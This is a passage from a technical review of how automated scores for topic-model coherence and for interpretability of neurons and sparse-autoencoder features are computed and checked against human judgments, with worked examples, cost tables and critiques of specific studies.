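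Before the experiment, Hoyle and colleagues had a theoretical reason to suspect that neural models might have inflated scores. Word embeddings contain much of the same co-occurrence information as PMI, so a model that uses them could get a high NPMI without helping readers understand the documents better. But ETM, the one model of the three that relies on embeddings, had the lowest NPMI.

Unfamiliar words are a better explanation. People said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. Across topics, coherence scores had a correlation of −0.29 with word familiarity. One D-VAE topic from the *Times* was "inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr, 9mo, nyse, outst, dec", which are abbreviations from company earnings reports. Because they often appear together in the newspaper, the topic had an NPMI of 0.56, one of the highest in the study, but people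 gave it an average rating of 1.60 out of 3.

Neither number is clearly wrong. The topic describes a real type of article, and 77% of people found its intruder. Someone who reads earnings reports would probably have rated it much higher. When the researchers removed answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's results improved on both tests. But NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models, so unfamiliar words explain only part of the disagreement.

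### Comparing topics and comparing models

In this experiment, NPMI correlated with the human results for individual topics. The rank correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the test, the collection and the reference corpus, and all were statistically significant. They support using NPMI to sort a long list of topics so that a person can inspect the lowest-scoring ones. They are not enough to justify using it to choose between models, because a score can track topic quality within each model and still be biased against one of them.

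Suppose two imaginary models have three topics each, and people rate the topics of both models 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. The first model's topics have NPMI scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The second model's topics use rarer words, which raises each score by 0.10, to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Within each model, NPMI ranks the topics in the same order as people do. Across all six topics, its correlation with the ratings is 0.63, about what Lau and colleagues found for Wikipedia. But the second model's average NPMI is 0.25 and the first's is 0.15, even though people rate the two models equally.

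Correlations between model averages, like the 0.90 and 0.98 from 2014, are the right kind of evidence for choosing models. But they rule out this problem only for the types of model in the validation study. If none of those models strongly favored rare words, the study couldn't have shown what happens when one does.

Chance is another source of error. To measure it, Hoyle and colleagues randomly drew two sets of 50 topics from the 150 in their study and treated them as the output of two models. They checked whether the two sets differed significantly in coherence scores and in human results, and repeated this 1,000 times. The false discovery rate, which is the share of significant coherence differences without a meaningful difference in the human results, was 31% to 48% for NPMI. It was 19% to 45% for C_v, another popular coherence score that builds on NPMI and uses a window of 110 words.

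These rates may be too optimistic for a real comparison. Each random set mixed topics from all three models, so the simulation left out any consistent advantage that one type of model has on the score. The opposite mistake was also common. The human results showed a significant difference in 47% to 78% of the cases where NPMI showed none.

In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) compared models by how useful they are for the work people do with them. In a sample of 50 studies from outside computer science, 94% used topic models to discover categories for people to read. The researchers therefore measured whether a model finds similar topics when its settings change, and whether it groups documents the way existing human-made categories do.

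LDA was much more stable than four neural models and matched the human categories most consistently. With 50 topics, its agreement with the categories of US congressional bills was 0.34, on a scale where random grouping scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. D-VAE, which clearly had the best NPMI scores in the earlier study, scored 0.24. On Wikipedia the scores were closer, at 0.32 for LDA and 0.30 for D-VAE. Neither stability nor agreement with human categories tests whether people can read a topic's word list, and the paper cites another study in which specialists preferred a neural model's topics to LDA's. The results are still a reason to doubt that rising NPMI meant better tools for analysing documents.

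### Specialised texts

The early validation studies mostly used news, books and encyclopedia articles. In *Large-Scale Correlation Analysis of Automated Metrics for Topic Models*, Lim and Lauw (2023) describe the overall evidence on whether coherence scores match human judgment as mixed. Some of the weakest results come from narrower collections.

In *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, Doogan and Buntine (2021) fitted LDA and MetaLDA, a variant designed for short texts, to tweets about Australian politics. They had four experts write a label for each topic or say that they couldn't, rather than asking whether it seemed easy to label. No coherence score correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic. The experts found no label for "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron", although it had the ninth-highest NPMI of 60 topics.

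A topic can also have an obvious label that is wrong. Experts gave the label "Gun control" to a list of words that included "law", "bill", "gun" and "control". When two experts read the topic's tweets, they found that the tweets were about Australia's foreign interference legislation. A score based only on the top words cannot reveal this error.

The number of experts who could label a topic ranges only from zero to four, so a weak relationship is hard to detect. But Doogan and Buntine also found practical problems that do not depend on the labels. MetaLDA had a higher NPMI than LDA when they averaged over the best half of the topics, but a lower one when they averaged over all of them. The best number of topics also depended on which coherence score they used. Newman and colleagues had hoped to do for topic models what automatic scores had done for machine translation. Doogan and Buntine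 also compare coherence scores to the translation score BLEU, but say that both are too crude for a complete evaluation.

The problem has continued with newer models. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* compares six types of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. The researchers chose C_v for its reputation for matching human judgment. They also had five philosophy students do word intrusion tasks with four topic words and one intruder. In the table, a higher C_v means a more coherent topic, and the model ranked first in word intrusion is the one whose intruders the students found most often.

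| Model | C_v with about 50 topics | Place in word intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.80 | 6th |
| CFMF | 0.72 | 5th |
| CFMF-emb | 0.70 | 2nd |
| NMF | 0.67 | 3rd |
| BERTopic | 0.62 | 1st |
| LDA | 0.55 | 4th |

Top2Vec had the best coherence at every size, but the students found only 69% of its intruders. They found 90% of BERTopic's, although its coherence was second lowest. Both models group documents using embeddings, but Top2Vec displays the words closest to the centre of a group in the embedding space, while BERTopic displays words that are unusually frequent in the group.

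The two rankings correlate at −0.6, but with only six models, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in four. The confidence intervals for the students' results are also wide. The study is therefore better evidence that C_v failed to identify the most readable model in this collection than that higher coherence generally makes topics worse.

As in 2009, intruders close in meaning to a topic could have distorted the results, so the researchers measured that closeness and adjusted for it. The adjustment lowered BERTopic's result by 1.35 percentage points but did not change the ranking.

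Top2Vec did better when five other students saw eight words and had to say whether they came from one topic or two. It had the best result of the six models, consistent with its high score for diversity, an automatic measure of how few top words its topics share. Its topics were easy to tell apart even though their words often didn't seem to belong together. Neither a single coherence score nor word intrusion alone would have shown that trade-off.

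### Language models as judges of topics

A program can also replace human judges by taking the same test. In 2014, Lau and colleagues trained a program to find intruder words from co-occurrence statistics. Its results on individual topics had correlations between 0.55 and 0.65 with people's. Two randomly chosen halves of the human workers had correlations of 0.74 and 0.77 with each other, so the program was a reasonable substitute, though not as good as another group of people. When scores were averaged over each model, the correlation between the program and people reached 0.95.

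Researchers now give such tasks to large language models. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* cites a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues that evaluates topic models this way, and Girrbach and Akata also used a large language model in their intruder test. These results are evidence about human readers only to the extent that people would find the same intruders.

Language models may judge specialised topics better than word counts do, because they can recognise related words that rarely occur close together. They also have a far larger vocabulary than most readers. A language model would probably recognise "6mo", "otc" and "nyse" as terms from financial reports, and could give a high rating to a topic that the people in the 2021 study rated 1.60. If one type of model produces many such topics, a language-model judge could overrate that type, as NPMI did, even if its ratings agree with people's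 on most individual topics.

Testing for this requires human results for several types of model, including recent ones. Nearly 4,000 human answers from the philosophy of science study are public. They cover six types of model, so researchers can check whether a language model would rank the types in the same order as the students did.

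## How an automated score for a feature is computed

A topic has top words that a judge can read and rate, but a feature has only an activation at every token, so another model first has to describe it in a sentence. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work follows. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain and score all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Later researchers applied the same steps to SAE features and looked for cheaper ways to score them.

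### From activations to a sentence

The first step is to run the model on a large corpus and record every feature's activation at every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens from a public collection of training text. The choice of corpus affects which features can get a score. In the paper's SAEs with 131,000 features, on average 15% of the features in a layer were never active in this sample, and 30% were active at most 200 times. With a corpus closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% were never active.

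Next, the researchers choose example texts for the explainer. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron was most active. Paulo and colleagues instead showed their explainer 40 texts of 32 tokens each, sampled from the whole range of a feature's activations.

The explainer receives each text with the active tokens marked and their activations listed underneath. Paulo and colleagues include an example in the instructions, where the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

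The judge then receives the explanation and a new set of texts, without the activations. Reusing the old texts would give a high score to an explanation that merely listed their marked words.

### Simulation scoring

In simulation scoring, the method of Bills and colleagues, the judge predicts an activation between 0 and 10 for every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations over all tokens in all the test texts:

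r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here, a is the real activation at a token, p is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The research group EleutherAI explains scoring with the example of a feature that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". In "They won't stop talking", the real activations might be 0, 0, 6 and 0. If the judge predicts 0, 2, 8 and 2, the correlation is 0.96. Halving every prediction would not change the correlation, so the judge has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their size.

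Most neurons and features are rarely active, so a random sample of text gives the judge little activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored their explanations on a mixture of random texts and the texts with the highest activations. This reduces the computation needed for scoring but biases the sample. Correlation no longer passes the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues on such samples.

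On a mixed sample, the judge also gets credit for two skills, telling active texts from random ones and finding the active tokens within a text. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 of the GPT-2 neurons, for which GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160. Predicting each text's true average activation at every token would have scored 0.288, even though it doesn't locate the active tokens. GPT-4 did not have those averages, but the comparison shows how much of a simulation score can come from the first skill alone.

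OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The procedure took a lot of computing power.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues proposed simpler tests for SAE features. A feature is inactive at almost every token, so they argue that most of its variation is between active and inactive, and that an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier.

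In detection scoring, the judge receives whole texts and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active texts for each feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 inactive ones. The score measures whether an explanation identifies the right kind of text, but not whether it identifies the right token.

In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The feature is active on the marked tokens in some texts and inactive on them in others. This rewards explanations that describe the right words, even if they leave out the context required for the feature to activate on those words.

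One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B model had a fuzzing score of 0.90 but a detection score of 0.43. Its explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The feature was active on "is" in "This is needed because", and in fuzzing, where that word was marked, the judge matched it to the explanation. In detection, the judge rejected the same text and accepted others that contained linking verbs but did not activate the feature. The explanation covered the right words but was too vague about where they had to appear.

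Fuzzing is also easier than simulation. The explanation for another feature, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" (web addresses that end with a request for specific data), scored 0.97 for fuzzing and 0.19 for simulation. The judge could easily recognise a marked piece of a web address, but in simulation it had to predict which piece would activate the feature.

The way a program places the marks can reveal the correct answer. Chen studied fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. For a set of GPT-2 features, inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average and active texts had 1.9. A simple rule based on the number of marks in the inactive texts, without the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active texts and the share of inactive texts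 classified correctly.

The judges may not have used this clue. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the score of one judge, a Llama model, changed by only 0.001. But a score of 0.84 is weaker evidence for an explanation if a rule can score 0.97 without any explanation.

### Embedding and surprisal scoring

Embedding scoring replaces the judge with a small neural network that embeds the explanation and each test text. The program ranks the texts by how similar their embeddings are to the explanation's, and the score is the AUROC of this ranking.

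Embedding scoring gives higher scores to explanations that share a subject with the active texts and does worse with features that depend on a single word. One feature was active on "plus" in sentences about construction costs, potato bread and comic books. Its explanation, about conjunctions and added information, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding. Another explanation, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Many of the active texts did mention movement, but the judge couldn't find the active tokens in simulation.

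Surprisal scoring asks whether the explanation makes a text easier to predict. For a text x and an explanation z, the judge computes

log P(x | z) − log P(x | z₀)

where z₀ is the stock description "Various unrelated sentences". If a text about banks has a log probability of −70 with the stock description and −64 with an explanation about banking, the difference is 6. This difference should be larger for active texts than for inactive ones, and the score is again an AUROC. An explanation about a single word probably has a disadvantage here, because it helps to predict only a small part of the text.

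Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations with all five methods and computed rank correlations between the scores. Simulation correlated at 0.75 with fuzzing, 0.44 with detection, 0.28 with embedding and 0.15 with surprisal. Embedding and surprisal correlated at 0.79 with each other. The scores therefore fall roughly into those that depend on finding tokens and those that depend on recognising texts, with detection in between. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. They also introduced intervention scoring, which measures a feature's effect on the model's output.

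### The cost of a million features

A person who spent one minute on each of a million features would need about eight years of full-time work. Hoyle and colleagues paid roughly $7 per topic for human judgments, and at that rate a million features would cost about $7 million.

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million features at $200. This covers only writing the explanations. Scoring costs much more, as their estimates show when scaled up to a million features with 100 test texts each:

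| Scoring method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $187,000 | $2,191,000 |

Embedding scoring would cost about $500. The faster version of simulation needs probabilities that the companies behind the best closed models did not provide, so researchers who wanted to use those models as judges had to pay the prices in the bottom row. These prices are a strong reason to prefer detection and fuzzing, even for someone who thinks simulation is the better test. They also encourage researchers to use few test texts and a small judge, both of which affect the score.

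### Too broad and too narrow

The "stop" feature shows how much a score depends on the inactive texts. This example uses ten active texts, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten inactive ones. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. We assume the judge applies each explanation literally and makes no mistakes.

If the inactive texts are random, they almost certainly don't contain "stop". Even if one token in 10,000 were "stop", ten texts of 32 tokens would have about a 3% chance of including it. The broad explanation then classifies all 20 texts correctly, while the narrow one gets 16 right because it misses the four texts with "won't stop".

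If we replace the random texts with ten that contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "the bus stop", the broad explanation wrongly matches all ten, while the narrow one still matches none.

| Explanation | Inactive texts | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Too narrow | Random | 1.00 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Too broad | All contain "stop" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
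| Too narrow | All contain "stop" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 80% |

The broad explanation's score falls from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, although neither the feature nor the explanation has changed. Each inactive text that contains "stop" lowers its score by 5 percentage points, so the two explanations tie at 80% when four of the ten contain the word. The correct explanation scores 100% on both sets of inactive texts, but the broad one matches it when those texts are random.

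Simulation has the same weakness. If every text has 32 tokens and the feature is equally strong wherever it is active, the broad explanation has a correlation of 1 when the inactive texts are random and 0.70 when they all contain "stop". The narrow explanation has a correlation of 0.77 in both cases. Bills and colleagues encountered this problem early. They credit a co-author, Leo Gao, with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that explanations were too broad.

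Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, according to Paulo and colleagues, so random texts seldom contain the words that would show an explanation is too broad. They suggest taking inactive texts from similar features instead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports detection scores for both kinds of inactive text. It uses up to 50 "harder negatives" per feature, which are texts on which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active.

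Another approach is to have a model write new texts from the explanation and check whether they activate the feature. When EleutherAI tried this with 300 explanations, a significant fraction did not lead to texts that activated the feature. Some of these explanations may have left out necessary context, but the model may also have written unsuitable texts. The test can also miss that an explanation is too broad. If a feature responds only to "don't stop" and the explanation is "the word 'stop'", the model might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop", and the explanation would score better than it should.

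*FADE* (2025) includes a test of this kind as one of four measures and warns that relying on a single measure often gives incomplete or misleading descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the same measures, and an explanation does well on its writing test if the new texts activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.

### The SAEBench score

SAEBench is a set of tests for comparing SAEs. Its interpretability score is a form of detection. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as the accuracy of the judge's predictions:

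score = (1/M) Σ 1(ŷₘ = yₘ)

M is the number of test texts, yₘ is 1 if the feature is active on text m and 0 if it isn't, and ŷₘ is the judge's answer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula but calls it "average precision", which is a different measure based on how a judge ranks the texts.

Each feature has 14 test texts: ten random ones, the two with the highest activations, and two sampled with a preference for high activations. The judge is GPT-4o mini. An SAE's score is the average over 1,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues support the method by citing Paulo and colleagues, who found that language models' judgments correlated with people's.

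Because most of the texts are random, a judge can score well by rarely answering "active". If all ten random texts are inactive, answering "inactive" every time gives 10 correct answers out of 14, or 71%. An SAEBench score of 0.71 could therefore correspond to a balanced accuracy of only 0.50. The broad explanation of the "stop" feature would probably score 100%. If two of the four active texts contained "won't stop", a judge using the narrow explanation would miss half of the active ones and still score 86%.

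*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a formula that closes this loophole. The judge sees four active and four inactive texts. If r⁺ is the share of active texts it accepts and r⁻ the share of inactive texts it rejects, the score is

2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

A judge that always gives the same answer now gets zero. An explanation that misses half of the active texts and makes no other mistakes gets 0.67. But the formula can't make the inactive texts harder to classify, so the broad explanation would still get a perfect score if none of them contained "stop".

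### Four influences on one number

An accuracy of 80% in the "stop" example could have four different causes. The explainer may have written the narrow explanation, in which case a researcher would need a better explainer. The explanation may be correct but the judge may have overlooked four active texts, in which case the researcher would need a better judge. The explanation may be too broad, with "stop" in four of the ten inactive texts, and the researcher would need different texts. Or the feature itself may be unclear. If it were active on "don't stop" and "won't stop" in six of the ten active texts and on unrelated things in the other four, even the best short explanation would miss those four, and the researcher might need a different SAE.

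Paulo and colleagues varied some of these influences separately. With the same explainer and judge, the median fuzzing score in Gemma 2 9B was 0.76 for features from an SAE with 131,000 features, 0.73 for an SAE with 16,000, and about 0.6 for neurons. Randomly assigned explanations scored 0.51. So some of the difference between neurons and features seems to come from how clear their patterns are.

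The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of SAE. Replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B as explainer lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70, twice the gap between the two SAEs. Replacing it as judge, with the explanations unchanged, lowered the score by the same amount. Llama 8B's published quartiles are also identical in both roles, for both detection and fuzzing, so one set of results may be a copying error. At least one of the two effects would still be real, and if a paper changed models between SAEs, readers could mistake that effect for a difference in interpretability.

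The wording of an explanation can affect its score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this with two language models by rewording explanations and scoring them again. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features, where 1 would mean that rewording made no difference. This share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. This counts against fuzzing, even though it had the highest correlation with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. The experiment used the same judge throughout, so it doesn't show how much changing the judge would affect scores.

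Researchers can separate some of these influences by changing one part at a time. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the models Qwen and Mistral each write explanations and judge the other's. If an SAE did better in both arrangements, its advantage would be less likely to depend on one pairing. Chen also gave a judge explanations of other features. On 49 GPT-2 features, the judge's average correlation fell from 0.331 with the right explanations to 0.013 with the wrong ones, which is good evidence that this judge relied on the explanations.

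It is harder to tell whether a low score comes from an unclear feature or a poor explanation, because a better explanation might always exist. To check, Paulo and colleagues had a person write explanations for 100 features that Llama 70B had also explained. The human explanations had a median fuzzing score of 0.75, about the same as Llama's 0.76, but scored higher in simulation, with 0.36 against 0.29. For these features, the fuzzing results give little reason to blame the explainer for low scores, while the simulation results suggest that Llama missed something a person could describe.

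## Do language-model judges agree with people?

Paulo and Belrose treat human evaluation as the gold standard for interpretability, and accept language-model judges only insofar as their judgments correlate strongly with human ones. Several research groups have collected human judgments to check for this correlation. Most of their studies cover 30 to 105 features, and the groups gave people quite different tasks.

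### Finding the odd text out

Paulo and Belrose's own test, intruder detection, is a version of word intrusion that uses whole texts. It needs no written explanation, so a poor explainer can't lower the score. The judge sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature and have the responsible tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has some of its tokens marked at random. The judge has to pick the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

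A feature's activations are ranked by strength and split into ten equal groups, and the four active texts in a question come from the same group. The feature's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the ten groups, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

Paulo and Belrose trained four SAEs on different layers of SmolLM2, a language model with only 135 million parameters, and acted as the human judges. They usually answered 10 to 20 questions about each of 105 features. The program mixed the features to keep questions about the same one apart, because a person, unlike a language-model judge, can remember a feature from one question to the next.

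The authors correctly identified 64% of the intruders, and 78% when the activations were strongest. They scored above 80% on one third of the features and below 30%, close to chance, on one in seven. People can therefore often recognise what a feature responds to without a written description.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 questions about each of the same features, and its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with Paulo and Belrose's own. It mostly scored lower than they did, which they consider good news because it suggests that the model was not finding convoluted patterns that people miss. But a stronger model might outperform people on some features, and its scores would then overstate how much a human reader can understand.

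Three other judges correlated with the human results nearly as strongly as Claude did, at 0.80 for Gemini Flash 2.0, 0.78 for QwQ 32B and 0.76 for Llama 70B. Llama 8B reached only 0.52 and found 27% of the intruders, so a very small model is a poor substitute for people on this task.

The four stronger models mostly had correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 with each other, higher than any of them had with people. The models might share habits that people lack, but noise in the human results would produce the same gap. A person whose true accuracy on a feature is 64% could easily score anywhere between 40% and 88% on 15 questions, and this noise lowers the correlation. The models' results should be less noisy because they answered up to 100 questions per feature.

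For a smaller set of 40 features, two human judges' results had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's results had a correlation of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's, so how well the model seems to match people depends on the person. Each judge answered only three to five questions per feature, so few that chance alone should often make two people's results differ. The correlation of 0.87 therefore suggests that they answered the same questions. If so, some of their agreement comes from particular questions being easy or hard rather than from the features.

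Paulo and Belrose also tried a variant in which all five texts activate the feature, but one does so much more strongly or weakly than the rest. If a feature were either on or off and had a single meaning, nobody should be able to find the odd text except by guessing. Llama 70B found it 51% of the time when four texts had the strongest activations and one had the weakest. When four had the weakest and one had the strongest, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that most features are not both on-off and single in meaning. They tested only a language model, so it is unclear whether people would notice the same differences.

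### How much 105 features can establish

A correlation from a sample is only an estimate. The usual way to find its uncertainty is to convert the correlation r into a quantity whose errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

A correlation of r = 0.83 has a Fisher z of 1.19. With n features, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.10 for 105 features. The 95% interval for z is 0.99 to 1.38, which corresponds to correlations from 0.76 to 0.88.

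Paulo and Belrose published an earlier version in July 2025 with 56 features, a human accuracy of 65% and a rank correlation of 0.85. The same calculation gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.91. Adding 49 features lowered the top of the interval but left the bottom unchanged. The formula slightly understates the uncertainty in rank correlations, so the true intervals are a little wider.

Even 0.76, the low end of the interval, would be strong agreement. But the interval only covers sampling error for features of the same kind, from the same small model, with the same human judges. Paulo and Belrose also applied their methods to features from Pythia-160M and from Gemma 2 9B, which is more than 60 times as large as SmolLM2. The automatic scores correlated with each other about as well as before, and they take this as support for using the methods on these models. But no human judges were involved,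 so the comparison can't show that the scores still track human understanding in a larger model.

### People compared with the other scores

Paulo and colleagues had earlier compared five explanation-based scores with human ratings. Their raters saw an explanation with a text and chose one of four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The researchers averaged the ratings over at least five texts per feature, using 700 texts for 81 explanations.

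Paulo and Belrose also compared their own human results with fuzzing, detection and a low-compute method they call example embedding. A small neural network embeds active and inactive texts. The program then measures how much more similar each new text, active or inactive, is to texts of its own kind than to texts of the other kind. The score is an AUROC, as in the older embedding method, but example texts replace the explanation.

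The next table compares the two studies. The first column of numbers shows ordinary correlations with the authors' accuracy at finding intruders, and the second shows rank correlations with the ratings of explanations.

| Automatic score | Human intruder detection, about 105 features | Human ratings, 81 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding, network trained for the task | 0.78 | |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.69 |
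| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 | |
| Simulation | | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Example embedding, ordinary network | 0.42 | |
| Surprisal | | 0.34 |
| Embedding of the explanation | | 0.32 |

Fuzzing did well in both studies. It matched the human intruder results about as closely as a language model doing the intruder task did. So dropping the explanation did not bring the score closer to human judgment here, though it did remove the explainer as a source of error.

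Detection did worse, although benchmarks such as SAEBench use a form of it. With 105 features, a correlation of 0.48 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.61. Part of the gap may exist because fuzzing is more like the tasks people were given. In the intruder test, people saw which tokens the program had marked, and the top rating in the older study also refers to tokens. Fuzzing judges also see marked tokens, but detection judges do not. A human test without marks might have favoured detection.

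In the July 2025 version of the paper, example embedding used a very small ordinary network and had a correlation of 0.48 with people. For the final version, Paulo and Belrose trained a larger network to handle the marks, which raised the correlation to 0.78. The paper's conclusion still states that the method agrees less with people than language models do, which no longer fits these numbers.

There is reason for caution about this improvement, because the network may have learned what scores well on fuzzing as well as what people recognise. The researchers trained it on about 300 features that had already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, and its scores correlate more strongly with fuzzing (0.87) than with people's judgements. The training features did come from a different model, so the network hadn't seen the test material.

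The human ratings of explanations are also limited, because the top option makes sense only for a text on which the feature is active. If raters saw mostly such texts, they had little chance to notice that an explanation was too broad.

In a similar comparison in 2023, Bills and colleagues showed people the same texts and activations that the judge had worked with and asked them to rate and rank several explanations of a neuron. People tended to prefer the explanations with higher simulation scores, more consistently so when the difference in score was large. This supports using the score to choose between explanations of one neuron, but is weaker support for using it to compare different neurons, because people ranked only explanations of the same neuron against each other.

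### A 97% match and a correlation of 0.74

Some later papers include a small human check of their own judge. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a training method that discourages SAEs from spreading one concept over several features. To check whether the method makes features harder to interpret, they had GPT-5 mini predict which of 15 new texts would activate each feature.

Three people recruited from a university did the same for 30 features. They read the example texts that the explainer had seen, wrote their own explanations, and made predictions for 15 new texts per feature, or 450 predictions each. Their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between their feature scores and the model's was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

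Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. The match rate counts the texts on which the person and the model gave the same answer. The correlation depends on whether features that scored higher with the model also scored higher with the person. If nearly all features have almost the same score, a few disagreements can change their order substantially.

Suppose a person and a language-model judge both classify 15 texts for each of ten features, and they agree on 146 of the 150 texts, or 97.3%. Both get all 15 right on three features, and both get 14 right on another three, making the same mistake. On two features the person gets 15 right and the judge 14, and on the other two the judge gets 15 and the person 14. The correlation between their scores across the ten features is 0.20.

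If we replace the three features that both judges scored 14 with unclear ones that both score 8, again with identical answers, the match is still 97.3%. The correlation is now 0.98, because both judges score the unclear features much lower than the rest.

The features in *C2R* were closer to the first case. GPT-5 mini gave most of the SAEs in the paper an average score near 0.92, so there was little variation to correlate. The correlation of 0.74 also comes from only 30 features, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 0.52 to 0.87.

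The high match rate is good evidence that GPT-5 mini would detect it if a new training method made features much harder to interpret. But the average scores of four of the five SAEs lay between 0.912 and 0.924, and the match rate provides no evidence that GPT-5 mini can correctly rank SAEs with such similar scores.

Jin and colleagues also scored the features with GPT-5, whose scores correlated with GPT-5 mini's at 0.81 to 0.94. Since the two models come from the same company and probably have similar training, their agreement can't replace agreement with people.

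A judge's scores can also correlate highly with people's scores and still differ greatly from them. If a judge scored every feature exactly 20 percentage points lower than people did, the correlation would be perfect. In Paulo and Belrose's study, Claude's lower accuracy did not affect the ranking, but it would have made a count of features above 80% too low.

### Grades for consistency and for function

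Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, used GPT-4o to grade features directly. The model read the texts on which each feature was most active and graded the feature from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). Human annotators graded 100 features with the same instructions. Their grades matched GPT-4o's for 91 features, differed by one point for seven, and differed by two points for two.

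The paper doesn't report a correlation, but its results show how far the disagreements could shift an average. The disagreements total 11 points over 100 features, so if GPT-4o had erred in the same direction every time, its average would be off by 0.11. The paper's new SAE averaged 4.44 and the runner-up 4.25, a difference of 0.19. The judge could produce a gap that large only by overrating one method and underrating the other.

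The annotators and GPT-4o also sorted the features into four types, such as those that respond to a single word and those that respond to a concept. Zeng and colleagues compare only the share of features in each type. People put 42% of the features in the concept group and GPT-4o put 38% there, but they may have chosen different features.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested a language-model judge on a harder question. Their software agent describes what makes a feature active, what the model becomes more likely to write when the feature is stronger, and how the two are connected. For example, a hypothetical feature in the paper is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". The judge grades the proposed connection from 1 to 5.

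Two researchers with experience of SAEs graded 40 of these interpretations without seeing the model's grades or each other's. Their grades had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's, and 0.87 with each other. When Liu and colleagues counted grades of 4 or more as a pass, the model's results matched one researcher's on 95% of the features and the other's on 92.5%.

This check has an advantage over most of the others because the human judges assessed the agent's final interpretations, after it had revised them repeatedly to raise the model's grades. Any revisions that raised those grades without convincing people should have led to disagreements between the model and the human judges, and there were few.

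The researchers had chosen features with low, middle and high grades, which tends to raise a correlation. When a second language model graded the interpretations of all 250 features, its rank correlation with the first was 0.65, lower than either person's. Most of the 250 had passing grades, so a narrow range of scores is again the most likely explanation. The study also tested only grades for a feature's function, so it doesn't validate scores for predicting when a feature is active.

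### One claim traced to its sources

Most papers that use an automated interpretability score cite an earlier validation instead of collecting human judgments. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) is an example. The researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They hoped each neuron would specialise in one thing, so that others could test interpretability methods on neurons whose meaning was already known.

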